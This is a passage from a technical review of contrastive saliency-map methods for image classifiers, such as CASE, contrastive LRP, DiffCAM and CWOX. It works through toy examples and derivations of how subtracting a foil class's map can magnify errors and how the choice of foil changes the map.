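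This goes further than weighted contrast, which gives the shared unit a small positive score of 0.07 and the distinguishing unit a score of 1. It does so because LRP sends the shared unit all of the third output's penalty but only four-fifths of the second output's relevance. In effect, the method scales every class's map to the same total before weighting it, which discards the fact that one logit was higher. Softmax-gradient LRP therefore does not explain the probability's gradient, even though the formulas are similar. Wang and Wang also consider its use of the softmax gradient as starting relevance insufficiently justified.

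### CASE

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, compares the target class $t$ with a contrast set $V$, the $k$ classes most often confused with $t$. It finds these classes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class on validation images. $V$ depends only on $t$, so every picture explained as a tiger shark is compared with the same classes. CASE does not set in advance how much to subtract.

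For each class, CASE computes the gradient $g$ of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations $A$. It averages the gradients over the contrast set and removes from the target's gradient the part that lies along this average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in V} g_v, \qquad g_t^{\perp} = g_t - \frac{\langle g_t,\bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,\bar g$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vector $g_t^{\perp}$ is the part of the target's gradient perpendicular to $\bar g$. CASE multiplies this part by the activations, sums over the feature maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

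With the foil as the only contrast class, CASE subtracts 1.017 times the foil's gradient in the toy classifier and leaves (0.02, 0.30, −0.30) before the ReLU, so feature A almost disappears. This is close to the logit difference, but only because the two gradients have nearly the same length. If the target's gradient is (4, 2) and the foil's is (2, 1), the difference is (2, 1), yet CASE leaves nothing because the gradients are parallel. The result is also empty when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as they do in a two-class model whose classes have opposite weights, even though all the evidence then separates the classes. Williamson and colleagues designed CASE for classes that a model often confuses. Such classes are more likely to have gradients pointing roughly the same way, so opposite gradients should be rarer in that setting.

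CASE can also change when a feature's weight shifts by the same amount for every class, which leaves the logit difference unchanged. For example, subtracting 5 from A's weight for every class, as in the previous section, changes the remainder in CASE from (0.02, 0.30, −0.30) to (0, 0.30, 0).

Williamson and colleagues checked whether the remainder ever comes close to zero in practice. In 4,774 maps from correctly classified pictures, it was never shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This rules out practically empty remainders in their experiments, but a remainder 1% as long as the original gradient would also pass the check, even though it would be vulnerable to error.

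### Losses, altered pictures and reference groups

Prabhushankar and colleagues build their contrastive Grad-CAM from a training loss. They calculate the cross-entropy loss as if the foil were the correct answer, and use the gradient of this loss in place of the gradient of a logit. The loss is $-\log p_f$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_f) = \sum_s p_s\nabla z_s - \nabla z_f,$$

where the sum includes every class. If the target has nearly all the probability, this is almost the gradient of $z_t - z_f$. Otherwise the remaining classes matter as well. In the toy classifier the result is (−0.20, 0.15, −0.16), and A becomes negative because it helps the foil beat the third class. The method thus answers "why not the foil?" more directly than "why the target rather than the foil?". One can also enter the predicted class itself as the foil, in which case the map shows what keeps the classifier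 from being certain. In a photograph of a bull-mastiff and a cat, it highlighted the cat.

In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues search for a small change to a picture's pixels that lowers the target's logit and raises the foil's while keeping the other logits about the same. They then compare Grad-CAM-style maps for the foil, computed without the ReLU, on the original and altered pictures. Places where the map falls after the change form a positive map, which stands for the target, and places where it rises form a negative map, which stands for the foil. Shared evidence should largely cancel because it is present in both pictures. To reduce noise, the method averages over several altered pictures and over noisy copies of the original. It scales the positive and negative maps separately, so their brightness does not show whether the target or the foil had more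 evidence. For comparisons with other methods, the paper's *Appendix* (2023) combines the two maps with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which scored best among the weights tried on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

DiffCAM does without class scores altogether. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, average each feature map over the picture to get a list of values $h$, and do the same for a group of reference pictures, whose mean is $\mu$. They look for the direction $w$ in which the picture stands furthest from that mean relative to the spread $S$ within the group. The solution is

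$$w = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix inversion stable. The components of $w$ then serve as the weights of the feature maps. Features that the picture has in common with the whole group drop out because $h-\mu$ is small for them.

DiffCAM's reference group can be pictures of the foil class, pictures of all other classes, or even other pictures of the same class. For handwritten zeros that a classifier had misclassified, Li and colleagues used ordinary zeros as the reference group, and the maps highlighted broken loops and stray strokes. But DiffCAM's formula does not include the classifier's last-layer weights, so the map can highlight a difference that is present in the classifier's features but does not affect its decision.

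The choices left to the user vary with the method:

| Method | What it subtracts | From what | Main free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The foil's logit | The target's logit | Foil; saliency method |
| Finer-CAM | $\gamma$ times the foils' average feature-map weights | The target's feature-map weights | Foils; $\gamma$; layer |
| Contrastive LRP | A map for all other classes, which share the target's score equally, or a map from the target's reversed weights | The target's LRP map | Version of the second map; LRP rules |
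| Mean, max or weighted contrast | The average, strongest or probability-weighted map of the other classes | The target's map | Type of contrast; saliency method |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | Relevance from the other classes, in proportion to their probabilities | Relevance from the target | LRP rules |
| CASE | The part of the target's gradient along the contrast set's mean gradient | The target's gradient | Size of the contrast set; validation data; layer |
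| Contrastive Grad-CAM | The foil's logit gradient | The probability-weighted average of all logit gradients | Foil; loss; layer |
| Counterfactual saliency map | The foil's map on an altered picture, and the reverse for the negative map | The foil's map on the original picture | Foil; size of the change; number of altered and noisy copies; layer |
| DiffCAM | The mean features of a reference group | The picture's features | Reference group; $\lambda$; layer |

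## Why can removing shared evidence make a map unstable?

Subtracting the foil's map from the target's removes whatever evidence and error the two maps share and keeps whatever differs, including errors introduced by the saliency method. Whether a contrastive map is less stable than a single-class map therefore depends on how much evidence the two classes share and how much error their maps share. This conclusion comes from a derivation, not an experiment, and real maps will meet its assumptions only roughly.

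### The error in a difference

Suppose someone makes both maps many times while changing something that should not matter, such as a random seed. At a given pixel, each score varies around its average with variance $s^2$, and the two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the difference is then

$$s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

Independent errors ($r=0$) double the variance, while perfectly correlated errors cancel. At $r=0.5$, the difference varies exactly as much as either map alone.

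The same rule applies when researchers compare two techniques on one test set. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* reports nine such comparisons, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.53. Correlations of this size make the standard deviation of the difference 16 to 31 per cent smaller than it would be with independent errors, which is far from full cancellation.

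The signal also shrinks as the maps become more alike. If two maps, treated as lists of numbers, both have length $L$ (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and their cosine similarity is $c$, their difference has length $L\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which approaches zero as $c$ approaches 1. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) compared explanations by cosine distance and found this resemblance beyond bird species too, in pairs such as truck and automobile, or dog and cat.

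If the errors in each map have a typical length of $\sigma$, the contrastive map's relative error is

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}}{L\sqrt{2(1-c)}} = \frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1-c}}.$$

Here $\sigma/L$ is the relative error of a single-class map, and the square root is the factor by which subtraction multiplies it. If the maps have a cosine similarity $c$ of 0.99 and their errors are independent, the factor is 10. If the correlation $r$ between the errors equals $c$, the factor is 1 and subtraction leaves the relative error unchanged. If $r>c$, the contrastive map is more stable than a single-class map.

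### The toy classifier with 4% errors

In the toy classifier, the contrastive score of the shared feature A is 5.0 − 4.9 = 0.1. Suppose 5.0 and 4.9 can each be off by 4%. If the errors go in opposite directions, A's score can fall to 4.80 − 5.10 = −0.30 or rise to 5.20 − 4.70 = 0.50. A looks like evidence for the foil at −0.30, and at 0.50 it outranks B, whose score of 0.3 is off by at most 0.012. In the target's single-class map, A stays between 4.8 and 5.2 and always ranks first.

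If both errors are 4% in the same direction, A's contrastive score stays between 0.096 and 0.104. This is still a 4% error, so subtraction has not magnified it.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. The next table assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4% and that B's score is exactly 0.3.

| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of A's contrastive score | Chance that A is negative | Chance that A outranks B |
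|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.02% | practically zero |

Even if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, A's score would have the wrong sign about one time in eight. For the contrastive map to be as stable as the single-class one, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.996, which is the cosine similarity between the two single-class maps.

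Nearly all of the error is in A's score, because only that score comes from subtracting two large numbers. In a photograph, the noise would therefore appear where both single-class maps are brightest. For the blue grosbeak and the grandala, that is the bird's blue body, which a contrastive map is supposed to leave dark.

A narrow margin between the logits does not by itself make the contrastive map unstable. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra that adds 5.0 to the "zebra" logit only and an elephant that adds 4.9 to the "elephant" logit only. The logits again differ by 0.1, but the contrastive map is (5.0, −4.9). Errors of 4% would barely change this map because each animal's evidence is large and specific to its class.

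### Which errors cancel?

The clearest case of cancellation is the shift common to all classes that Wang and Wang describe, where the correlation is 1.

Whether noise in the picture makes the contrastive map less stable depends on the network. The gradient of the logit difference is $J(x)^T(w^t-w^f)$, where $J(x)$ holds the slopes of the features that all classes use. If noise changes these slopes by $\Delta J$, the error in the map is $\Delta J^T(w^t-w^f)$, so similar weights make both the signal and the error small. In the simplest case, where the entries of $\Delta J$ are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the errors in the two single-class maps equals the cosine similarity of the two classes' weights. Similar classes then have similar errors, and the contrastive map need not be less stable than the single-class maps.

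This can fail if the features that separate two classes are more sensitive to noise than the features they share. For example, the fine detail of a bird's plumage might be more sensitive than its outline. It can also fail if the pixels strongly influence the shared features but only weakly influence the distinguishing ones. The two maps would then be more alike than the two sets of weights, but their errors might not be. The effect of retraining is harder to predict because it changes the weights, and the two classes' weights may not change together.

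Methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, can have independent errors for the target and the foil even when the model and the picture stay fixed. This happens if a user runs LIME separately for each class and masks different patches each time. Using the same patches for both classes is safer. When hiding the bird's body lowers both logits, an unlucky choice of patches will distort both fits in much the same way, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With ordinary least squares, fitting the logit difference directly gives the same answer as subtracting two fits that used the same patches.

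Work on Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over random orders of adding the parts, also recommends estimating a difference directly. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) compares the contributions of two data owners. It proposes sampling the difference because separate estimates have independent errors. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which studies choices made by language models, takes the difference within each sampled order before calculating a standard error. In one example, the travel times of two options differ in value by 0.17, with a standard error of 0.04. For two independent samples, it adds the variances and notes that numbering their draws alike does not pair them. Drawing new orders also cannot remove errors in the model scores, which the method reuses. Neither paper studies pixels, but the same arithmetic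 applies to them.

Subtracting less also reduces the error, but it changes what the map measures. If we subtract 0.6 times the foil's logit, Finer-CAM's default, A's score in the toy classifier is 2.06. Independent errors of 4% would give it a standard deviation of 0.23, or 11% of the score, compared with 280% when the full logit is subtracted. But A now ranks far above B, so the map is stable mainly because it still contains much of the shared evidence.

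Zhang and colleagues tried different strengths of subtraction. For each one, they masked the highlighted pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. The result was best at a strength of 0.8 and slightly worse at 1. Growing noise could explain the decline, but they did not test whether it does.

### Small remainders in a projection

CASE avoids part of this problem because it removes the target gradient's entire component along the contrast set's mean gradient, whatever its size. In the toy classifier, errors of 4% in opposite directions can raise A's score under the logit difference from 0.1 to 0.50, but its score under CASE stays at about 0.02.

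The projection protects only against errors along that one direction. Suppose the classes share two features, and both have a weight of 3.5 for the target and for the foil. CASE gives each feature a score of about 0.01. If the target's weight for one is 4% too high and its weight for the other is 4% too low, their scores become 0.15 and −0.13. These errors change how the shared evidence is split between the two features but not its total, and the projection does not remove them.

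How much such an error matters depends on the length of the remainder. Let $\rho$ be this length as a fraction of the target gradient's length, and let $\varepsilon$ be the length of the error on the same scale. An error perpendicular to both the remainder and the mean contrast gradient turns the remainder by an angle of $\arctan(\varepsilon/\rho)$. For an error of 2%:

| Length of the remainder | Angle between target and mean contrast gradients | Turn caused by the error | Cosine similarity to the correct remainder |
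|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53° | 1.4° | 0.9997 |
| 20% | 12° | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 5% | 2.9° | 22° | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.6° | 63° | 0.45 |
| 0.01% | 0.006° | 89.7° | 0.005 |

A remainder turned by 22° is still close to the correct one, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. If the remainder were only 1% of the gradient's length, the same error would make up most of the result. The toy classifier's remainder is 8.5% of the gradient's length, so this error would turn it by 13°.

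As with subtraction, errors that affect the target's and the contrast set's gradients in the same way largely cancel, but errors in the mean contrast gradient alone do not, because they change the direction that CASE removes.

Williamson and colleagues found no vanishing remainders in their 4,774 CASE maps, which came from four networks with up to 500 correctly classified images for each. They counted a remainder as vanishing if its length was below a millionth of the gradient's length. They chose this limit before looking at the results, and also tried a hundred-millionth and a ten-thousandth.

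The last row of the table shows that even the loosest limit rules out little. A remainder falls below it only if the two gradients point in the same direction to within 0.006°, which is very unlikely for long lists of numbers from a trained network. Williamson and colleagues recorded the length of every remainder but published only the counts below the limits, so their check does not show how many remainders were around 1% or 5%. The check also leaves out misclassified pictures, for which a user may particularly want to know why the network confused two classes.

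### What rescaling hides

A heat map can make a weak remainder look strong, because software usually scales each map so that its largest value has full brightness. For example, the positive part of the toy classifier's contrastive map, (0.1, 0.3, 0), becomes (0.33, 1, 0). The picture would be exactly the same if every contrastive score were a hundred times smaller.

Rescaling multiplies signal and error equally, so it does not change the ratio between them. But it hides how faint the map was, which is a useful sign that error may dominate. An error of 0.01 is about 3% of a score of 0.3 but more than three times a score of 0.003, and after rescaling both maps would be equally bright. Sixt and colleagues obtained near-identical LRP maps under the $z^+$-rule. The difference between two such maps is usually at most 0.14% as long as either map, so drawing it at full brightness would magnify it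 at least 700 times.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes the same problem for heat maps of different images. When software draws the maps separately, the highest value in every map gets the same shade, even if these values differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a concept, such as a texture, appears in a picture. In one comparison using pictures that did not contain the concept, the activation was 0.0001 with fixed limits for each concept, but 0.44 when each map used its own minimum and maximum.

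Rescaling can also spread a local error across the whole map. If an error raises A's contrastive score to 0.50, A gets full brightness and B's brightness falls from 1 to 0.6, although B's score is still 0.3. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* recommends using one scale for a set of maps, based on the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, so that a few extreme values do not set it. For contrastive maps, the single-class map provides a natural scale. B would then have 6% of full brightness, which is hard to see but fairly reflects its size. Printing this percentage next to an ordinary rescaled map would also keep the pattern visible.

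### When the classifier is nearly certain

Maps of a softmax probability can also be faint because their gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when the target's probability $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) calls this saturation and notes that, once the classifier is confident, an input ten times as far from the decision boundary gets almost the same probability.

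Saturation is a separate problem from shared evidence. When two similar classes are nearly tied and have most of the probability, as in the toy classifier, the factor is close to its maximum of 0.25. It becomes tiny when the target is far ahead.

The factor doesn't change the pattern of a single map, but it affects comparisons of map size and averages across maps. If a little noise lowers the target's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the factor grows almost tenfold. A test that measures the raw distance between the two maps would then show a large change even if their patterns were identical. When a method averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, a copy with a target probability of 0.5 would have about 250 times the weight of a copy with 0.999.

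Rounding, however, can change the pattern. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. If a two-class classifier's target logit is 15 higher than the foil's, the exact value of $1-p$ is $3.1\times10^{-7}$, but a standard single-precision softmax calculation gives $3.6\times10^{-7}$. The target's gradient then gets a weight 17% larger than the foil's, and the shared evidence no longer cancels. With the toy classifier's weights for A and B, A's score would be 2.7 times B's instead of a third of it. Once the target's logit leads by about 17, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 and the target's weight becomes zero. The map then shows only the foil's gradient with its sign reversed.

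Explaining the target's log-odds also avoids this rounding error, provided the software calculates them from the logits, not the rounded probability. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes a similar case for log-odds in methods that trace a language model's predictions to its training data. The paper adds that log-odds do not guarantee a sizeable gradient in earlier layers, because that gradient also depends on the network's slopes. For the same reason, log-odds cannot enlarge a remainder that is small because two classes have similar weights.

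### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to test whether contrastive maps become less stable as two classes become more similar. The derivation shows how instability can arise, but not how common it is.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned a network to tell teapots from vases. To explain a picture of a teapot, it found the most similar picture of a vase, extracted the concepts the network used for each, and dropped those that occurred in both. It then tested whether the number of remaining concepts changed when the pictures were rotated or noisy. The concepts were divided into four groups by relevance. Turning the pictures upside down changed the number significantly only in the least relevant group, while noise changed it in all four. The paper contradicts itself on whether noise made the explanations longer or shorter.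 The number of concepts can also stay the same while the concepts themselves change, and testing one pair of classes cannot show whether similarity between classes affects stability.

Williamson and colleagues retrained one network with five random seeds and found that the ranking of saliency methods by class sensitivity stayed the same. They measured class sensitivity by the overlap between two classes' maps within each network, so a contrastive map could still change from one network to the next. Zhang and colleagues compared the target class with the second, third and fourth most likely classes, but they measured the effect of masking pixels rather than stability. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) evaluates the continuity of attributions and how much they change between classes, but it studies contrastive training and does not compare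 pairs of classes by similarity.

A direct test could use one classifier and pair each target class with foils whose last-layer weights range from very similar to unrelated. For each pair, an experimenter would add the same noise to the image and record the relative change in the contrastive map and in both single-class maps. They could then estimate $r$ and $c$ and check whether the square-root formula predicts the magnification. The test would need to include several saliency methods, because *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) found that, for ordinary maps of medical images, the ranking of diseases by stability depended heavily on the attribution method, even with the same architecture and training procedure.

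## How much does the map depend on the comparison class?

The error calculations so far kept the foil fixed, but the foil can also change. If the user names a new foil, the map should usually change too. But if the method picks the foil, a tiny change to the picture can make it pick a different one and produce a very different map, even though the user's question stayed the same.

### Another foil is another question

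In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller considers an algorithm that labels a picture as a crow. The magpie's white colouring helps explain why the label is "crow" instead of "magpie", but feathers do not. If the foil were a bat, feathers would be a good answer.

Prabhushankar and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a Bugatti Veyron, a sports car sold as a coupe and as a convertible. Their contrastive map highlights the roof when the comparison is between those two versions, and the sloping bonnet when it is with an Audi or a Volvo with a boxier front. They also tested a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. It gave a distorted photograph of a lighthouse 0.58. The map for "why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" marked distortion in the lighthouse. The map for "why 0.58, rather than 1?" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky, which makes sense if a perfect score requires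 less damage everywhere.

For maps made by subtraction, we can calculate how much a new foil should change the result. If $\phi_t$, $\phi_f$ and $\phi_g$ are the single-class maps of the target and two foils, then

$$(\phi_t-\phi_g)-(\phi_t-\phi_f)=\phi_f-\phi_g.$$

Replacing the foil changes the contrastive map by the difference between the two foils' own maps, whatever the target is. If those maps are similar, the change is small, but it can still be large compared with what remains after the foil's map is subtracted from the target's. In the toy classifier, the foil's map is (4.9, 0, 0.3). Replacing it with a foil whose map is (4.8, 0.1, 0.3) changes the contrastive map from (0.1, 0.3, −0.3) to (0.2, 0.2, −0.3). Feature A's score doubles and ties with B's, even though the foils' maps have a cosine similarity above 0.999. This change is correct, but few users would expect it from such similar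 foils.

### When the method picks the foil

Max contrast always compares the target with the highest-scoring other class. Suppose a classifier scores three parts of a bird as follows, and all other classes have much lower logits. A small change to the picture then raises the second foil's logit by 0.2.

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Foil 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
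| Foil 2, before | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Foil 2, after | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 8.1 |

The contrastive maps, in the order head, wing, tail, are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Max contrast | (0, 0, 1.0) | (1.0, −0.1, 0) |
| Weighted contrast | (0.48, 0.05, 0.52) | (0.52, −0.05, 0.48) |
| Foil 1 throughout | (0, 0, 1.0) | (0, 0, 1.0) |

Max contrast switches from foil 1 to foil 2, and its map shifts from the tail to the head. Weighted contrast, which weights the foils by their probabilities, only lowers foil 1's weight from 0.525 to 0.475. Its map marks both the head and the tail before and after the change, but their ranking by score reverses, so a test based only on the highest-scoring part would report a complete change.

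Weighted contrast changes gradually because a foil's weight $\alpha$ changes at a rate of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ per unit of its logit, and this rate is never more than a quarter. A logit change of 0.2 can therefore move the weight by at most 0.05. But if foil 2's logit rose from 3 below foil 1's to 3 above it, foil 1's weight would fall from 0.95 to 0.05, and weighted contrast would switch almost as completely as max contrast.

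Scores this close do occur. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a padlock that ResNet50 misclassified. Its top guesses were "necklace" at 13.0%, "whistle" at 12.7%, "magnetic compass" at 11.4% and "stopwatch" at 8.9%. In slides of the same title, co-author Nevin Zhang (2024) links "necklace" to the chain and "whistle" to the lock's appearance. Max contrast would explain "stopwatch" by subtracting the necklace map, but the logit for "whistle" is only about 0.02 lower than the one for "necklace". A barely visible change to the photograph could therefore determine whether the method subtracts the necklace map or the whistle map.

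Retraining can have the same effect, since two versions of a network may have different runners-up on the same picture. Using the same named foil each time prevents the switch. If a user wants the runner-up as the foil, the software should at least print its name next to the map.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast on birds

Wang and Wang compared the three contrasts on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They applied each contrast to Grad-CAM without the final ReLU and showed the maps for the top three classes on four photographs.

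Mean contrast gave almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM. It averages over 199 other species, so each counts for only 0.5% of what it subtracts. If feature A from the toy classifier counted 4.9 for one lookalike species and nothing for the other 198, mean contrast would lower A's score only from 5.0 to about 4.98. Wang and Wang add that positive and negative scores from different species cancel in the average. The average probably also contains little of what all birds have in common, because training is unlikely to produce large weights shared by every class. Mean contrast can't suffer from foil switching, but here it also removes little of the evidence that similar species share.

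Max contrast had a different problem. For one photograph, the classifier gave 48% to the groove-billed ani, 25% to the fish crow and 18% to the shiny cowbird. The ani's map used the crow as its foil and the crow's map used the ani, so the two maps were exact negatives and the cowbird affected neither. According to Wang and Wang, the bird's head supports both the ani and the cowbird, but the cowbird more strongly. Weighted contrast showed this in the ani's map, where the weights based on these probabilities are about 49% for the crow and 35% for the cowbird.

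It is reasonable for the ani and crow maps to be exact negatives, because evidence for the ani over the crow is also evidence against the crow relative to the ani. But a user who looks only at these top two maps will learn nothing about the cowbird, which has an 18% probability. Max contrast compares the head's support for the cowbird and the ani only in the cowbird's map, where the ani is the foil.

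Weighted maps can also look like negatives of each other. In the photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network mistook for a northern fulmar, the fulmar has 94% of the weight in the albatross's map, and the albatross has 82% in the fulmar's. Wang and Wang point out that maps for the top two classes look complementary when those classes dominate.

They also compared the contrasts numerically, using nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They changed each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the sign of a gradient map. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than mean contrast, max contrast or the plain logit gradient. This result is nearly guaranteed, because weighted contrast has the same pattern as the gradient of the target's probability, and for very small changes no other direction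 raises that probability faster. The test confirms the mathematics but does not show that a user asking about one particular foil should prefer weighted contrast.

### Equal penalties

Iwana and colleagues illustrate the danger of contrastive LRP's equal penalties with a small network in which one hidden unit contributes strongly to the target. The penalties from two other classes cancel that unit's relevance, and the credit goes to the wrong input. The effect appears with these contributions:

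| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Output 2 (target) | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Output 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Unit 2 matters most to the decision. Without it, output 3 would score higher than the target, 2.4 to 2.0. Without unit 3, the target would still score highest, 3.0 to 1.5.

Contrastive LRP starts with a relevance of 5 at the target and −2.5 at each of the other outputs. It then divides each output's relevance among the hidden units in proportion to their contributions to that output. Unit 2 receives 3.0 from the target, −2.5 from output 1 and −0.5 from output 3, for a total of zero. Unit 3 receives 2.0 from the target and −1.25 from output 3, which leaves 0.75. The input to unit 3 therefore gets all the positive relevance.

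Softmax-gradient LRP assigns the penalties by probability, so output 3 gets 88% of the total and output 1 gets 12%. If the target again starts with 5, the method now correctly assigns 1.52 to unit 2. Unit 3 gets −0.20, which the final step sets to zero.

Equal weighting of the other classes, which Iwana and colleagues blame, is only part of the cause in this example. Mean contrast also weights the classes equally, yet it gives unit 2 a score of 2.2 and unit 3 a score of 1.25. It subtracts contributions to each class's own logit, whereas contrastive LRP gives output 1 a penalty of 2.5, although its logit is only 1.0, and assigns all of that penalty to unit 2. Softmax-gradient LRP has a similar weakness and would produce the same pattern as contrastive LRP if outputs 1 and 3 were equally probable.

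When there are many classes, equal penalties may also be too weak on the classes that share features with the target. Iwana and colleagues remark that contrastive LRP seems to have more difficulty with photographs of water ouzels, because ImageNet has about 60 classes of birds. The other birds together receive only about 6% of the penalty, and the rest goes to classes that may be unrelated to the picture. This could explain the difficulty, although the researchers based their remark on example maps, not on a measurement. Equal penalties and probability weighting both did poorly on a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", where the sauce was only a minor part of the picture and evidence for other classes overwhelmed it.

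### Contrast sets fixed in advance

CASE takes its contrast set from a confusion matrix, so a small change to the picture cannot alter the set. But the set may not suit a particular picture. If the network usually confuses tiger sharks with other sharks but scores "submarine" close to "tiger shark" in one murky photograph, CASE still removes only the features that tiger sharks share with other sharks.

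Williamson and colleagues tested contrast sets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 classes on four networks. For each size, they measured the overlap between the maps for the network's top two classes. They also removed the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 15 per cent of pixels and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The number of contrast classes made little difference to either result, although the overlap curves for VGG-19 separated slightly. Increasing the share of pixels had a much larger effect.

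This suggests that the number of foils matters little for average performance. But neither measurement compares a one-foil map with a ten-foil map of the same picture and class, so they don't show whether individual maps are stable. For example, with one foil, CASE might mark a shark's snout for the top class and its tail for the second. With ten foils, it might mark the gills and the dorsal fin instead. The overlap between the two classes would be zero both times, even though both maps had changed completely. The fall in probability could also stay the same if the network relies equally on the snout and the gills. A direct test would measure the top-k overlap between the one-foil and ten-foil maps for each picture.

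Williamson and colleagues caution that a confusion matrix assumes stable, non-overlapping relations between classes, which may not hold when data are scarce or very unbalanced. Data can be scarce even on ImageNet, whose validation set has 50 photographs per class. If a network classifies 40 of them correctly, there are only ten mistakes with which to rank 999 possible foils. The choice of the third-ranked foil may then depend on a single photograph, and a set of ten foils may include classes that the network never confused with the target.

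### Grouping confusable classes first

Two classes can both score highly because they are rival labels for one object, or because the picture contains two objects. Xie and colleagues argue that a contrastive method should treat these cases differently. In one of their examples, ResNet50 gives the following probabilities to a photograph of a cello and a guitar:

| Cello | Acoustic guitar | Banjo | Violin | Electric guitar |
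|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.9% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Max contrast would compare the cello with the acoustic guitar, a different object in the picture. Weighted contrast would give the violin only 13% of the weight, although "violin" is the main alternative label for the cello.

Their method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), groups the classes first:

1. Run the classifier on many pictures, usually the training set, and list its top classes for each.
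2. Build a tree that groups classes which often appear in the same lists. The algorithm for this step was designed to find topics in documents from words that occur together.
3. For a new picture, use the tree to divide the top classes into groups. The cello and the violin form one group here, and the guitars and the banjo form another.
4. Subtract maps between groups to find the region that supports each group.
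5. Within that region, subtract maps between the classes of the same group.

In the example, the last step marks the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin". The groups depend on the classifier's behaviour, not on the meaning of the labels. "Screwdriver" and "syringe" are close together because they look alike, while "mouse" and "computer keyboard" form a group because they often appear in the same pictures.

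CWOX is closely related to weighted contrast. It treats several classes as one by taking the smooth maximum of their logits, the same quantity that one version of DiffGradCAM subtracts. If CWOX uses gradient maps of these combined logits, its last step is weighted contrast with the foils limited to one group. For the cello, this limit raises the violin's weight from 13% to 100%.

Xie and colleagues evaluated CWOX on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with two networks and two underlying saliency methods. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels in order and tracked the target's probability multiplied by one minus the combined probability of its rivals. This score should fall quickly if the contrastive map is faithful. The area under the curve was 11 to 20 per cent smaller for CWOX than for a one-stage version that subtracted a map of all the other top classes at once. However, the test counted only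 classes in the target's own group as rivals, which is the comparison CWOX makes and the one-stage version does not.

In the CWOX study, 120 students tried to match two heat maps to two easily confused labels. Postgraduates in a machine learning course were right 83% of the time with CWOX, 57% with a one-stage contrastive method and 45% with single-class maps. First-year undergraduates scored 75%, 51% and 40%. Guessing would give 50%, so the single-class maps did not help. The study does not isolate the benefit of grouping, because its one-stage method multiplied one map by the inverse of another instead of subtracting.

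Grouping does not always make the choice of foil stable. Williamson and colleagues suspect that the learned groups may make CWOX brittle, although CASE also depends on patterns of confusion estimated from data. CWOX also has a cut-off for the top classes. In the 10,000-photograph experiment, it kept the fewest classes whose probabilities totalled more than 95%, up to a maximum of five. For the cello photograph, that rule would keep only the cello, the acoustic guitar and the banjo, which total 95.6%. The cello would then be alone in its group, and its final map would be an ordinary single-class map limited to the cello's region. If the cello's probability fell from 83.9% to 83.0% while the other two stayed the same, the total would be 94.7%, so the violin would enter the list and become the cello's only foil within the group.

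## How is instability measured?

Most of the examples so far compared a handful of numbers, where any change is easy to see. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so researchers need a score for how far apart two maps are. They choose the score based on what changed between the maps, and whether a high or low score is good depends on whether the map was supposed to change.

### Noise in the input

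Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the maximum sensitivity of a map $\phi$ as its largest change over all pictures $x'$ within a distance $r$ of the original picture $x$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert$$

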